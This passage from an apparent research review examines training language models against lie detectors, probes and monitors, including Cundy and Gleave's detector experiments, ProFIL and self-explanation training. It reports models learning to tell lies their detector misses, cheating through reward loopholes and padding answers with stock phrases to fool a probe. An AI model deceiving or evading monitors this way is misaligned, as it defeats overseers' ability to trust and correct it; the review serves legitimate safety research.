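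Much of the 58% reduction doesn't depend on training against a readout, since the untrained model achieved about 31% with the same detection probes and inserted corrections. The 10% reduction is more relevant to the loop because it remains when all the probes are off. Training rewarded only the retractions and corrections, so the improvement in the original answers was a side effect and is hard to explain as the model fooling the grading probes. The model made about as many claims per answer as before training (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it didn't improve by saying less. Its score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less.

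After training, Prasad and colleagues checked whether the grading probes also worked on the trained model's activations. They used the probes to pick the best of 32 responses, once with the starting model's activations and once with the trained model's. The share of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same. This is encouraging for Nanda's first question, but it comes from a single training run. The check also tests only which response the probes rank highest, so it would miss a shift that lowered all the scores equally. And because the reward never depended on the trained model's activations, the test doesn't show how well the probes would work if it did.

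The frozen copy protects the grading probes against drift in the activations. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary, attributes the probes' survival partly to the copy on the grounds that no gradient can flow through probes that read it, but a reward sends no gradient through a probe on the live model either. The main results include no run with the grading probes on the live model, so we can't tell how much the protection against drift contributed. Goodfire calls the probe test "only a first data point", and Prasad and colleagues write that longer training might change the outcome.

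The labels are also somewhat circular, because Gemini both checked the claims used to fit the probes and graded the final answers. The trained model could exploit any blind spots Gemini has and still look better in the evaluation. The researchers audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk. One reason they used probes was cost. Grading the first 300 steps cost about $3,800 with probes, and they estimated that it would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini and web search.

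### ProFIL

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, used a frozen scorer to address a different problem. Models that reason step by step often keep going after they have reached the answer, for example by restating a finished derivation under a new heading. Parekh and Goyal call this *reasoning theater*, and their method for reducing it is ProFIL.

They label theater automatically by telling the model, after each step of a solution, to stop and give its final answer. The first step at which this produces the correct answer is the *commitment point*, and every later step counts as theater. If the commitment point of a ten-step solution is the fourth step, the last six steps are theater. A solution that never reaches the correct answer counts as having no theater. They train a probe to predict these labels from the starting model's activations, then keep both the probe and the copy fixed.

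During GRPO training, the model writes eight solutions to each problem. A checker tests whether each one is correct, and the frozen scorer estimates how much of it is theater. If the estimate is above a threshold, the solution gets no reward, even if it is correct. Prasad and colleagues also used a frozen copy for the reward in Features as Rewards, although Parekh and Goyal describe that method as reading the changing model and contrast it with their own.

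The table compares models trained with and without the filter. The theater columns show the share of solutions that the probe flags. For ToolUse, they show the share of a solution's planning blocks that the probe flags, averaged over solutions. Accuracy is measured with *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

| Task | Test problems | Theater, no filter | Theater, ProFIL | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, ProFIL |
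|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 500 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 131 | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| ToolUse (choosing tools) | 68 | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 500 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Parekh and Goyal summarize this as a reduction of 11–100%, but the 100% is from GSM8K, where flagged solutions fell from three to none. On MMLU-Redux the count fell from eight to four, and on ToolUse the confidence intervals overlap. The effect is clear only on LiveCodeBench, where flagged solutions fell from 35 to 10.

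These figures come from the probe that shaped the training, so they can't rule out evasion. To check the result independently, Parekh and Goyal asked GPT-4.1 to judge 100 LiveCodeBench solutions from each model without seeing the probe's scores. It rated 49% of the solutions free of theater without the filter and 73% with it. In a second test, a judge saw pairs of solutions and chose the one with more padding for its length. It chose the unfiltered model's solution in 71% of pairs on GSM8K, 72% on ToolUse, 58% on MMLU-Redux and 57% on LiveCodeBench. By the probe's scores, however, there was almost no theater to remove on GSM8K, and LiveCodeBench improved the most. The judge's results and the probe's scores change in the same direction, but they don't seem to measure quite the same thing.

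Parekh and Goyal also repeated the stop-and-answer test on new LiveCodeBench solutions and compared the results with the frozen probe's scores. The probe had an AUROC of 1.000 before, during and after training, higher than the 0.928 it had on held-out solutions when they first fitted it. So the starting model's activations still separated theater from useful reasoning in the trained model's text. This result doesn't cover the trained model's own activations, because the frozen probe was never applied to them. A new probe fitted on the trained model gives some evidence about those. It flagged 6.9% of solutions with the filter and 29.0% without, close to the frozen probe's 7.6% and 26.7%.

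The filter's effect on LiveCodeBench accuracy depends on how accuracy is measured. The highest accuracy during training, with sampled answers, was 37% with the filter and 30% without. At the final checkpoint, with greedy decoding, it was 18.3% with the filter and 21.4% without (24 and 28 of 131 problems), a difference that could easily be chance. A real loss of accuracy would not be surprising, though. Because theater can occur only after a model has found the correct answer, solutions with more theater are correct more often. Among the unfiltered model's solutions, 33% of the third with the highest theater scores were correct, compared with 9% of the third with the lowest. On a task where correct solutions are rare, the filter therefore discards some of the few correct solutions that training could learn from.

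Simply penalizing length produced the shortest LiveCodeBench solutions but raised the theater rate to 37.4%. Running the frozen scorer took about 319 milliseconds per solution, compared with 533 for a training update on the same solution. Parekh and Goyal trained only one model per condition, so none of these comparisons accounts for variation between training runs.

### The path through text

In both systems, the model could still have found wording that the frozen scorer misjudged, as some models trained against Cundy and Gleave's lie detector did.

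*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, shows how quickly this can happen with a weak anchor and no other check on the answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the model must write an equation that uses each of three or four given numbers exactly once and equals a target. A program can check the answer exactly.

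After ordinary training with this program as the reward, a linear probe on the activations at the end of the model's reasoning predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.982. When the model wrote 16 answers and the probe picked one, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. The students then used the same probe as the only reward for 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

The probe's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. For about 30 steps nothing seemed wrong, but by step 60 the probe's score was 0.95 and accuracy was 39%. In a second run, started from an earlier checkpoint, the score and accuracy diverged almost immediately. A developer who saw only the probe's scores would have thought both runs were going well.

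The students traced the failure largely to style. In the data used to fit the probe, correct solutions tended to contain phrases such as "step by step" and "this works", so the probe had partly learned to recognize those phrases. The students counted seven kinds of stock phrase and found at least three kinds in 15% of the normally trained model's solutions and in every solution from the second run. In that run the phrases no longer had any relation to correctness. One typical solution introduced a step-by-step analysis and then gave an equation that used one of the numbers twice.

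Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the scored model as a frozen reference, but they reloaded it from the latest checkpoint in each round. The probe's weights stayed fixed while the model under it changed, so activation drift could also have affected the scores. Yeung and Ramaswamy also write that the model had "gradient access" to the probe, by which they mean that the score was the reward, since no gradient passed through the probe. A truly frozen copy of the model would probably not have prevented the failure, because the stock phrases were in the text and the copy would have processed them too.

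The students also found a possible sign of internal change. Before this training, pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction affected accuracy no more than pushing them in a random direction. Afterwards, at one particular push size, accuracy was 8 points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one. But the original test used only 97 partial solutions, so the standard error of this difference is about 6 points and the result could be chance.

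The weak anchor, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, probably contributed. At the exact maximum of such an objective, a difference of 0.01 in the probe's score would multiply the odds between two answers by exp(10), or about 22,000, so even a small preference for a stock phrase could eventually dominate the model's answers. The experiment is a student project with one small model and one run from each starting point, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

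Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried two gentler uses of the probe. In one, they multiplied the probe's score by the checker's to get the reward, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1 whatever the probe's score. In the other, they used the probe to select four of every eight answers for training and took the reward from the checker. Accuracy on the first equation the model wrote was 61.1% and 59.8% respectively, compared with 58.3% for training without the probe. The differences were not significant in their more cautious analysis. Neither method led to a collapse.

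ProFIL also combines a probe with a checker, but its checker tests whether the solution is correct, while its probe looks for theater. The model can't give up correctness to get a better theater score, but it loses nothing by writing padding that the probe misses. In the Countdown project, the checker and the probe both judged correctness, so fooling the probe gained the model very little.

A developer who trains against deception would need a similar check on honesty itself. In the app example, someone could compare each answer with the internal log and withhold the reward from every denial. But the probe was supposed to replace that laborious comparison. If the developer checks only some of the answers, a convincing lie in an unchecked answer gets as much reward as the truth, and more if users prefer it.

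## What decides whether training with a lie detector produces honesty

In Cundy and Gleave's setup, expensive labellers review only the answers that the lie detector flags, so a lie that the detector misses still earns a higher reward than the truth. Some of the trained models were honest anyway, and Cundy and Gleave looked for the conditions that led to honesty.

### How the detector's errors reach the model

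Most runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The detector is a logistic regression on the original model's middle-layer activations at the last token of an answer. Cundy and Gleave fitted it on 2,925 of their 65,000 pairs of answers and used 325 more to set the threshold. They then used it only to influence the labels on another 58,500 pairs.

For each pair, a simulated labeller prefers the lie to the truth with probability

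exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

where the truth has a reward of 1, a missed lie 2 and a caught lie −1. Labellers thus prefer the lie in 73% of pairs if the detector misses it and in 12% if the detector catches it. (The paper gives 5% for the second figure, but its formula yields 12%.) With a detector that catches 70% of lies, the labels favor the lie in about 30% of all pairs.

DPO trains on these pairs directly. GRPO needs a score for every new answer, so Cundy and Gleave first trained another copy of Llama, the *reward model*, to predict the labellers' preferences. Under GRPO, the model being trained can exploit a blind spot in the detector only if it produces a pattern in the labels and the reward model learns that pattern.

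### Deception rates under different settings

With GRPO, the outcome depended sharply on the detector's true positive rate. A model trained with a detector that caught 95% of the lies in the dataset deceived in 8% of its answers, though errors by the judge, GPT-4o, could account for much of that. A model trained with a detector that caught 57% deceived in 93% of its answers. In the main results, the change from mostly deceptive to mostly honest models came at a true positive rate of roughly 70–75%. In an appendix, it came near 60% with the ordinary reward model and near 75% with a stronger one, which learned from the exact rewards instead of pairwise preferences. So a better reward model made deception more likely, presumably because it could better distinguish missed lies from caught ones.

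With DPO, deception instead rose gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates. But the original Llama model already deceived in 22% of its answers on this dataset, often when the prompt said that outsiders had compromised the assistant or when the lie was harmless. The result therefore shows that DPO didn't make the model much more deceptive, but it isn't evidence that DPO made the model honest.

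The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when the penalty's weight β was below 0.05, and deception fell toward zero as β increased. With a detector that caught about 90%, β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave think the honesty in that case came from the reward model, whose training data contained too few missed lies for it to learn what they had in common. With DPO, β had no significant effect.

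They also compared models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. All three sizes became mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies, and there was no clear trend at lower rates. Lies might be easier to detect in larger models, since the detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion. But larger models might also learn a detector's blind spots from fewer examples.

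### What a lie pays

Suppose a model lies without regard to the detector, which catches a share τ of its lies. The average reward for a lie is then

2(1 − τ) − τ = 2 − 3τ

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, so lying gets a higher average reward only if τ is below one third. Cundy and Gleave use this formula to explain why a developer would want a detector. In one of their examples, 10% of answers are lies and the budget covers careful labels for 18,000 of 120,000 answers. If the developer picks those answers at random, the labels catch 15% of the lies, and the average reward for a lie is 1.55. If the developer instead spends the budget on fitting a detector that catches 80% of lies and reviewing the answers it flags, the average reward for a lie is −0.4.

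GRPO produced deceptive models with a detector that catches 60% of lies, which by this reasoning should be more than good enough. Training probably favored the lies that the detector misses. This is an inference from the payoffs, but it fits the results, because the detector used in training missed nearly all of the lies that the deceptive models told.

We can work out how strong this selection has to be. If training makes missed lies k times as common relative to caught ones, the share of lies that the detector catches falls from τ to

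τ / (τ + k(1 − τ))

This is below one third when k is greater than 2τ/(1 − τ). The table compares this requirement with the GRPO results. The 70% and 88% rows come from the stronger reward model, and the other two come from the ordinary one.

| True positive rate | Average reward for indiscriminate lying | k needed for lying to pay | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.00 | 1 | – |
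| 57% | 0.29 | 2.7 | 93% |
| 70% | −0.10 | 4.7 | about 90% |
| 88% | −0.64 | 14.7 | about 25% |
| 95% | −0.85 | 38 | 8% |

If training had found the exact maximum of the objective, it would have selected far more strongly than this. Suppose the reference model lies in 10% of its answers and the detector catches 95% of those lies. Missed lies then make up 0.5% of answers and truthful ones 90%. With β = 0.1, the default in these experiments, the earlier factor of exp(1/β) would make the model tell about 120 missed lies for every truthful answer. Only a detector that caught more than 99.9% of lies would prevent this.

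The two calculations therefore put the switch at 33% if training doesn't select among lies, and above 99.9% if it selects perfectly. The observed switch falls between these values, and its position probably depends on how often training samples a lie that the detector misses. GRPO sampled eight answers to each prompt. At the start of training, with the same 10% rate of lying, a group of eight contains at least one missed lie 22% of the time if the detector catches 70% of lies, but only 4% of the time if it catches 95%. DPO trains on fixed pairs, so it never samples new lies.

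### Errors that training can and can't learn

If selection is the problem, a detector with random errors should be much safer than a real one of the same accuracy, because a model can't learn to prefer lies that the detector misses by chance. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this idea on cheating. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it collect the reward without solving them, and penalized it when a monitor flagged cheating. They ran each setting ten times.

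Some of the monitors were artificial, made by flipping a random 10% or 30% of the true labels. They did as well as or better than real probes and language-model judges of equal or higher accuracy at preventing cheating and preserving the model's programming performance. Results with the artificial monitors also roughly matched the expected rewards. With 10% random errors, the average reward was 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. With real monitors, most runs ended in cheating. A monitor's accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to how well it would work during training.

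Comparing average rewards can also predict the outcome when every lie earns the same reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained models to judge whether a program contains a bug. The verdict "correct" earns a reward of b without any check. The verdict "buggy" earns r, but only if the model also gives an input on which the program fails, which it manages with probability p. For a buggy program, the honest verdict therefore earns pr on average, while bluffing by answering "correct" earns b. Across seven conditions covering logic puzzles, programs and school mathematics, no run that started with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly every time.

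When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve. At a ratio of 0.95 on one set of logic puzzles, all four runs with a real checker recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, because the model got better at producing valid evidence. In four control runs, a lottery rewarded the honest verdict at the model's initial success rate, regardless of the evidence it gave, and honesty collapsed in all four. With a lie detector, the model can instead get better at lying, as training finds more of the lies that the detector misses. The threshold should then move in the opposite direction, so a detector that makes lying less rewarding than honesty at the start may not do so later. This is again an inference, since Bottman and Oblomkov didn't use a lie detector.

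Their experiments also show that a developer can raise the reward for honesty too far. At a ratio of 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Similarly, an assistant rewarded too heavily for admitting incidents might start confessing to ones that never happened.

False alarms may also increase deception. Cundy and Gleave tested a cheaper variant of their method, which saves 48,600 expensive labels in their example, where the detector penalizes every flagged answer without a review, even if the answer is truthful. Most models were honest when the detector caught 80–90% of lies, but deception increased again above 90%, where false alarms become common. The payoffs don't explain this increase, because even if 10% of truthful answers lose 2 points, telling the truth still earns 0.8 on average, far more than lying indiscriminately. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the false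 alarms gave the reward model extra information about the detector. The results are preliminary, and one model accounts for much of the increase.

Cundy and Gleave's detector uses activations from a frozen copy of the original model, while Wong and colleagues' probe uses activations from the model being trained. On the same text, the probe's scores were on average 0.24 lower with the trained model's activations than with the original model's. Before this shift appeared, the model had already learned to cheat in ways the probe missed. Since the score was used only as a reward, the shift must have been a side effect. Perhaps the weight changes that made low-scoring answers more common also lowered the scores of other text. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them, the shift disappeared, but the model still learned to cheat in some runs.

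### The switch as a jump in the distribution map

Changing the threshold of a logistic detector has the same effect as changing its constant b. Cundy and Gleave trained models with many different thresholds, so they measured the distribution map along one direction, although they didn't describe their experiment that way. With the stronger reward model, lowering the true positive rate by 18 percentage points, from 88% to 70%, raised the share of deceptive answers by about 65 points. The earth mover's distance between the data from these two models is at least about 0.65, because the average label changes by that much.

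The steep stretch near the switch determines the sensitivity ε, and elsewhere the data hardly respond. If every refitted detector catches more than 90% of the current model's lies, the loop might never reach that stretch. It could then settle even though the contraction theorem doesn't guarantee this for the map as a whole.

The effect of the KL penalty agrees with the theory, in which a stronger penalty limits how far the data can move. The toy model's anchor worked the same way but could only preserve the probe's signal, while the KL penalty also affected how often the model lied. The penalty helped because the reference model was mostly honest. A penalty toward a deceptive reference model would keep the trained model deceptive.

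The theory has no separate term for exploration, which matters only through its effect on the distribution map. That map is much steeper for GRPO than for DPO, so a loop that was settling under DPO may stop settling if the developer switches to GRPO between rounds.

The reward history may also matter. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model at a generous ratio, then cut the ratio to 0.92. The model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. When the same model was trained at 0.92 from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and was at most 47% after 160 steps. So two models under the same reward can behave very differently, as in the version of the theory with memory. Starting with a strict detector and relaxing it later might therefore work better than starting with a lenient one, although nobody appears to have tried this with lie detectors.

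Cundy and Gleave never refitted their detector, so their results cover only the first half of a round. Refitting could have helped it catch more lies, because many of the lies from the model trained with the 57% detector scored below the threshold but well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms. Further training might then have made the model honest, or it might have taught the model to tell lies that scored even lower.

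### Refitting after training against toxicity

Wehner and Fritz did refit their probes after training Gemma-3-1B to be less toxic, both with DPO and with supervised training. In the supervised runs, the model learned to imitate 10,000 toxic comments, and the probe penalty was meant to keep it from becoming more toxic. The table shows the share of toxic responses after training and the AUROC of three kinds of probe. Before training, 22–23% of responses were toxic.

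| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

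With DPO, refitted probes worked best when ten probes had chosen the training pairs. With supervised training, the type of signal made little difference to how well they worked. The probe used in the penalty got slightly worse, from 0.974 to 0.942, while a new probe reached 0.973. We would expect this when the gradient passes through the probe, since it can lower the probe's accuracy without removing the information the probe was fitted to find.

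The penalty hardly reduced toxicity. The difference between 38% and 35% is three responses out of 100, which could easily be chance. In a separate test with ten probes, Wehner and Fritz increased the penalty's weight from 1 to 1,000, and toxicity stayed between 32% and 42% with no consistent decline. The probe still worked after these runs partly because training against it had so little effect. Under DPO, toxicity fell by 8 or 9 points, but with 100 prompts the standard error of that difference is over 5 points.

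The AUROC figures also come from a single random seed, so they are uncertain too. If they were computed on the same 100 prompts, the figure for the model trained with one probe is based on only about 14 toxic responses. Moving one of those responses from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by about 0.07, as much as the gap between one probe and ten. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary when a developer can refit.

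Held-out probes aren't a safe substitute for refitting. In *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, researchers at Aether Research trained Qwen3-8B against one monitor and tracked several held-out ones. The held-out monitors sometimes got worse too. Training against a language-model monitor could weaken a probe, and training against a probe could weaken a language-model monitor. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so only changes in the text could have weakened them. Most of the monitors also got slightly worse when the model trained against none of them. The experiments used one model in one programming environment, with few runs for some comparisons.

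### Refitting at every step

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* comes closest to testing a full loop. It compared keeping the probe frozen during training, updating it after every step, and replacing it after every step with a new one fitted from scratch. The gradient passed through the probe to the activations. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Mistral 7B started at 0.73 and ended at 0.61 with a frozen linear probe, 0.06 with an updated one and 0.09 with a new one at each step. For Llama 3 8B with its refusal behavior removed, the score fell from 0.76 to 0.53, 0.22 and 0.10 respectively.

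Refitting made training against a probe far more effective, but the models seldom learned to refuse. At the selected checkpoints with updated probes, at most 1% of responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Many of the others avoided the request or were disrupted text. The change was also easy to undo. Further training on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of four probe-trained Llama models to the level of an unsafe model, in one case from 0.09 to 0.83.

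The honesty results looked better. Qwen3-14B's answers remained coherent, and its honesty score under pressure was 0.63 with one updated probe and 0.70 and 0.75 with two kinds of multi-probe detector. A language model judged the answers' honesty, so the improvement doesn't rest on the probes' own scores. But the test had only 100 items, and the experimenters also used it to choose the best checkpoint, which tends to inflate the result.

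New probes still separated honest from deceptive text after training, but mostly on the kind of text used to fit them. On the pressure test, a new probe had an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.72 afterwards. When the experimenters fitted a new probe at every step of the harmfulness training, some later layers became harder to read, which somewhat supports Nanda's worry about repeated refitting.

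Each refit in this experiment used the current model's activations on the same labelled texts, so it shows whether the model still represents a known set of lies differently from a known set of truths. In the app example, those texts would include the flat denial and the full admission. If training led the model to give a misleading half-truth instead, no refit would include it.

Two other systems do collect new data. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert model grades the latest model's answers every few hundred steps, and a reward model learns from the new grades before training continues. Changing the length of this interval generally had little effect on the results. *ActProbe* (2026) retrains a failure detector for a robot at every step of reinforcement learning. The detector cuts short attempts that are likely to fail, but the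 robot's reward depends only on whether it completes the task. Like the bank, the developer has outcomes that don't depend on anyone's judgment. Both systems show that frequent refitting is practical, but neither includes a deception probe's score in the reward, so they don't show how refitting affects such a probe.

Wong and colleagues ran something close to one round of the loop with restarts. They fitted a probe on answers from three unmonitored runs that had learned to cheat, then trained the original model again with the probe as a monitor. No run with the same three seeds learned to cheat, and the probe's scores didn't shift. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but its scores on the same text fell by 0.32 on average. Changing the seed, which mainly changes the order of the training data, was enough to affect whether the probe kept measuring the model correctly.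 A developer who refits a probe on one run and tests it on a repeat of that run would miss this drop.

These experiments also need a comparison with training that doesn't involve a probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked probe performance while GRPO trained a model on an ordinary coding reward. Performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714 with a frozen probe, and to 0.792 with a probe refitted at each checkpoint. About half of the loss remained after refitting, even though the reward didn't depend on the probe.

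None of this work tested whether the probe converges. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, some probes ended about 90° from where they started, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also about 90° apart, so that angle is weak evidence of whether a probe is still moving. The angle between successive probes would be more informative, but it can be large even when the model hasn't changed. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes to different samples of responses from the same model, and the probes' average cosine similarity was 0.25, or an angle of about 76°.

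A more reliable test would compare predictions, as Mofakhami and colleagues' version of the theory does. The developer would score the same answers with each refitted probe and check whether successive probes' scores get closer each round, until they differ no more than the scores of two probes fitted to different samples from one model. The answers should include new ones from the latest model, labeled independently of the probe, because two probes can agree on every old answer and still disagree on answers the model has learned to give since.

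## Training a model to explain itself while its behaviour changes

A readout can also be an explanation that the model writes about itself. Developers can improve this kind of readout directly by training the model to write accurate explanations, but the model may learn to repeat an explanation that is no longer true of it.

Suppose the app assistant's prompt includes a note that the finance chief hates bad news. When the developer asks about the incident, the model denies it if the note is present and admits it if the note is removed, so an accurate explanation of the denial is "Without the note, I would have admitted the incident." The developer collects thousands of such explanations and trains the model to write them. But the same weights produce the explanations and the answers, so this training can change the answers too. If the model now admits the incident with or without the note,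 the explanation it learned describes an earlier checkpoint.

### Explaining a frozen copy

A developer can avoid this problem by not training the model being explained. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept a *target* model fixed and trained an *explainer* to answer questions about it. The explainer started as either a copy of the target or a different model.

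Some questions were about what kind of text activates a given direction in the target's activations. If the direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". Others were about *activation patching*, in which an experimenter copies activations from one text into the processing of another. For example, the target completes "Paris is the capital of" with some activations copied from the same sentence about Rome, and the explainer predicts whether the answer changes and to what. A third group was about *input ablation*, which means removing part of the input. For example, the explainer predicts how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: B".

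The table compares explainers that started as a copy of the target with explainers that started as another model of similar size. For feature descriptions, the score is a language model's rating of how closely the description matches a reference. For the other tasks, it is the percentage of exactly correct predictions.

| Task | Target | Copy of the target | Other model | Target without training |
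|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature descriptions | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can. But two close relatives of the Llama target described its features as well as an exact copy did, scoring about 77. A much larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers aligned its activations with the target's. Similar activations therefore seem to matter more than size.

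The labels in this design stay fixed and correct because the target never changes. The explainer also can't make a wrong explanation true by changing its own behaviour. The drawback, as with a frozen scorer, is that if a company deploys the explainer as its assistant, the explanations describe a model that nobody is using. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this design isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

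### Labels from an earlier checkpoint

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to explain itself and then checked which version of the model its explanations described. The model sees an input x and a question q about how its answer would change without a *cue* C, a part of x that may influence the answer. The correct counterfactual explanation e states whether the answer would change on x∖C, the input without the cue, and what it would be.

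To make the labels, Guo and colleagues ran the original model on x and on x∖C. If it answered A with the hint and B without it, the label was "would change to B". They then trained the model to minimize

average of −log p(e|q) + λ · average of KL(p₀(y|x) ‖ p(y|x))

where p is the model in training and p₀ is the original. The first term rewards the model for reproducing the labels. The second is a KL penalty that anchors the model's ordinary answers to the original's. Its weight λ was 1 in the main experiments.

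They trained Qwen3-8B separately on three tasks:

- **Hint-MMLU** has 14,042 multiple-choice questions with an inserted hint, and the model explains whether the hint changes its answer.
- **AITA** has 24,966 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The cue is a system prompt that frames the story, and the model explains whether the framing changes its verdict.
- **Refusal** has about 23,000 training requests, some harmful and some harmless. The cue describes the user's role, such as a sex-education teacher, and the model explains whether the role affects its decision to refuse.

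Before training, the model gave the correct explanation only 14–18% of the time, even with examples in the prompt.

After training, Guo and colleagues ran the trained model with and without the cue on held-out questions and made new labels from its current behavior. They scored its explanations against these labels and against labels from the original model. On Hint-MMLU the explanations matched the current behavior 88% of the time and the original behavior 78.5% of the time, although every training label described the original. The explanations also matched the current behavior more often on the other two tasks. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*.

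The gap comes entirely from questions where the two sets of labels differ. For those questions, the explanations matched the current behavior 79% of the time on Hint-MMLU, 82% on AITA and 63% on Refusal. The effect also appeared on Hint-MMLU in four other models, from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B.

Without the anchor, the result reversed, and the explanations matched the original model's behavior better than the current model's. The model's behavior also changed much more. During training on Hint-MMLU, the anchored model gave the same pair of answers as the original, with and without the hint, on about 86% of questions. This fell to about 54% for the unanchored model, mostly because its answers with the hint changed. Other researchers also train on explanations alone. For example, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) computes the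 loss only on constructed one-word explanations, so its labels could also stop matching the model's behavior during training.

The anchored model had a real advantage in explaining itself, which it did correctly 88% of the time. Its behavior hadn't simply become easier to predict. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the anchored model's explanations and behavior. The copy explained the anchored model correctly 78.5% of the time, no better than the anchored model had explained the original.

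This test is in effect a second round of the loop, with new labels and a restart from the original weights. The copy again explained its own behaviour better than the behaviour its labels described. That can happen only if the two differ, so one relabelling hadn't brought the loop to a stable point. Guo and colleagues ran the test as a control and did no further rounds.

### Did the explanations move, or the behavior?

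A better match between explanations and behaviour doesn't show which of them changed to fit the other. The training loss compares explanations with fixed labels, not with current behaviour, so it doesn't directly reward the model for changing its behaviour to match its explanations. But if both depend on the same internal computation, training on explanations could also change behaviour. For example, a model that learns to write "my answer would not change" might start ignoring the hint.

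A model's explanations can stay accurate when new training data changes its behaviour. Guo and colleagues made up multiple-choice questions about nonsense science, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", and trained the model to give particular answers. They supplied explanation labels only for Hint-MMLU, not for these questions, but the model still explained its behaviour on them correctly 90.5% of the time. An anchored model that had never seen the questions could predict that behaviour only at chance.

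On nonsense questions the model hadn't seen in training, its explanations were right 79.8% of the time. On these questions the model nearly always followed the hint, so "my answer would change" was correct about three quarters of the time. But the explanation also had to name the answer the model would give without the hint, and those answers were spread almost evenly over the four options.

Guo and colleagues also mixed in more ordinary training data: real conversations, unusually warm responses that make models more sycophantic, general web text, and blunt refusals of harmful requests. Each shifted the model's behaviour on the task it was learning to explain. In all four cases, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. They also predicted its current behaviour better than explanations from a model trained without the extra data.

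A developer could therefore train a model on explanations alongside other training and use its explanations to notice unintended changes, without making new labels each time. Nobody appears to have tried this while also training against a deception probe. The other training in these experiments gave the model no reason to hide the effect of a cue. In the app example, "Without the note, I would have admitted the incident" exposes a lie, so a reward that favors lying could also favor a false explanation. Guo and colleagues say it is not yet known whether explanations stay faithful if a model learns to deceive.

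### Shared computation

*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) points out that an explanation can match what a model does even if the model reached its answer by a different internal process. Guo and colleagues therefore used activation patching to test whether the explanations depend on the same activations as the answers.

They took pairs of Hint-MMLU questions with the same hint, where removing the hint changed the model's answer to one question but not to the other. They copied the activations at one layer and token from one question to the other, and measured how far the answer shifted on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete switch). They then did the same with prompts that asked for an explanation, which contain the same question text. They repeated this at many layers and tokens, then compared the two sets of shifts.

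The shifts in answers and explanations had a correlation of 0.89 in the anchored model, 0.527 in the unanchored model, and 0.20 in the original model. The original model was given the same pairs of prompts, so the prompts' shared text can't account for the high correlation. Training with the anchor seems to have made the explanations draw on the computation behind the answers.

The evidence is weaker for the other half of the explanation, the answer the model would give without the hint. When Guo and colleagues patched that answer, it shifted together with the explanation in only one direction of copying, and the shifts were about half as large. The test was also noisier because the tokens they patched weren't shared between the prompts. The researchers have no explanation for the difference between the two directions.

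### How closely the labels must match

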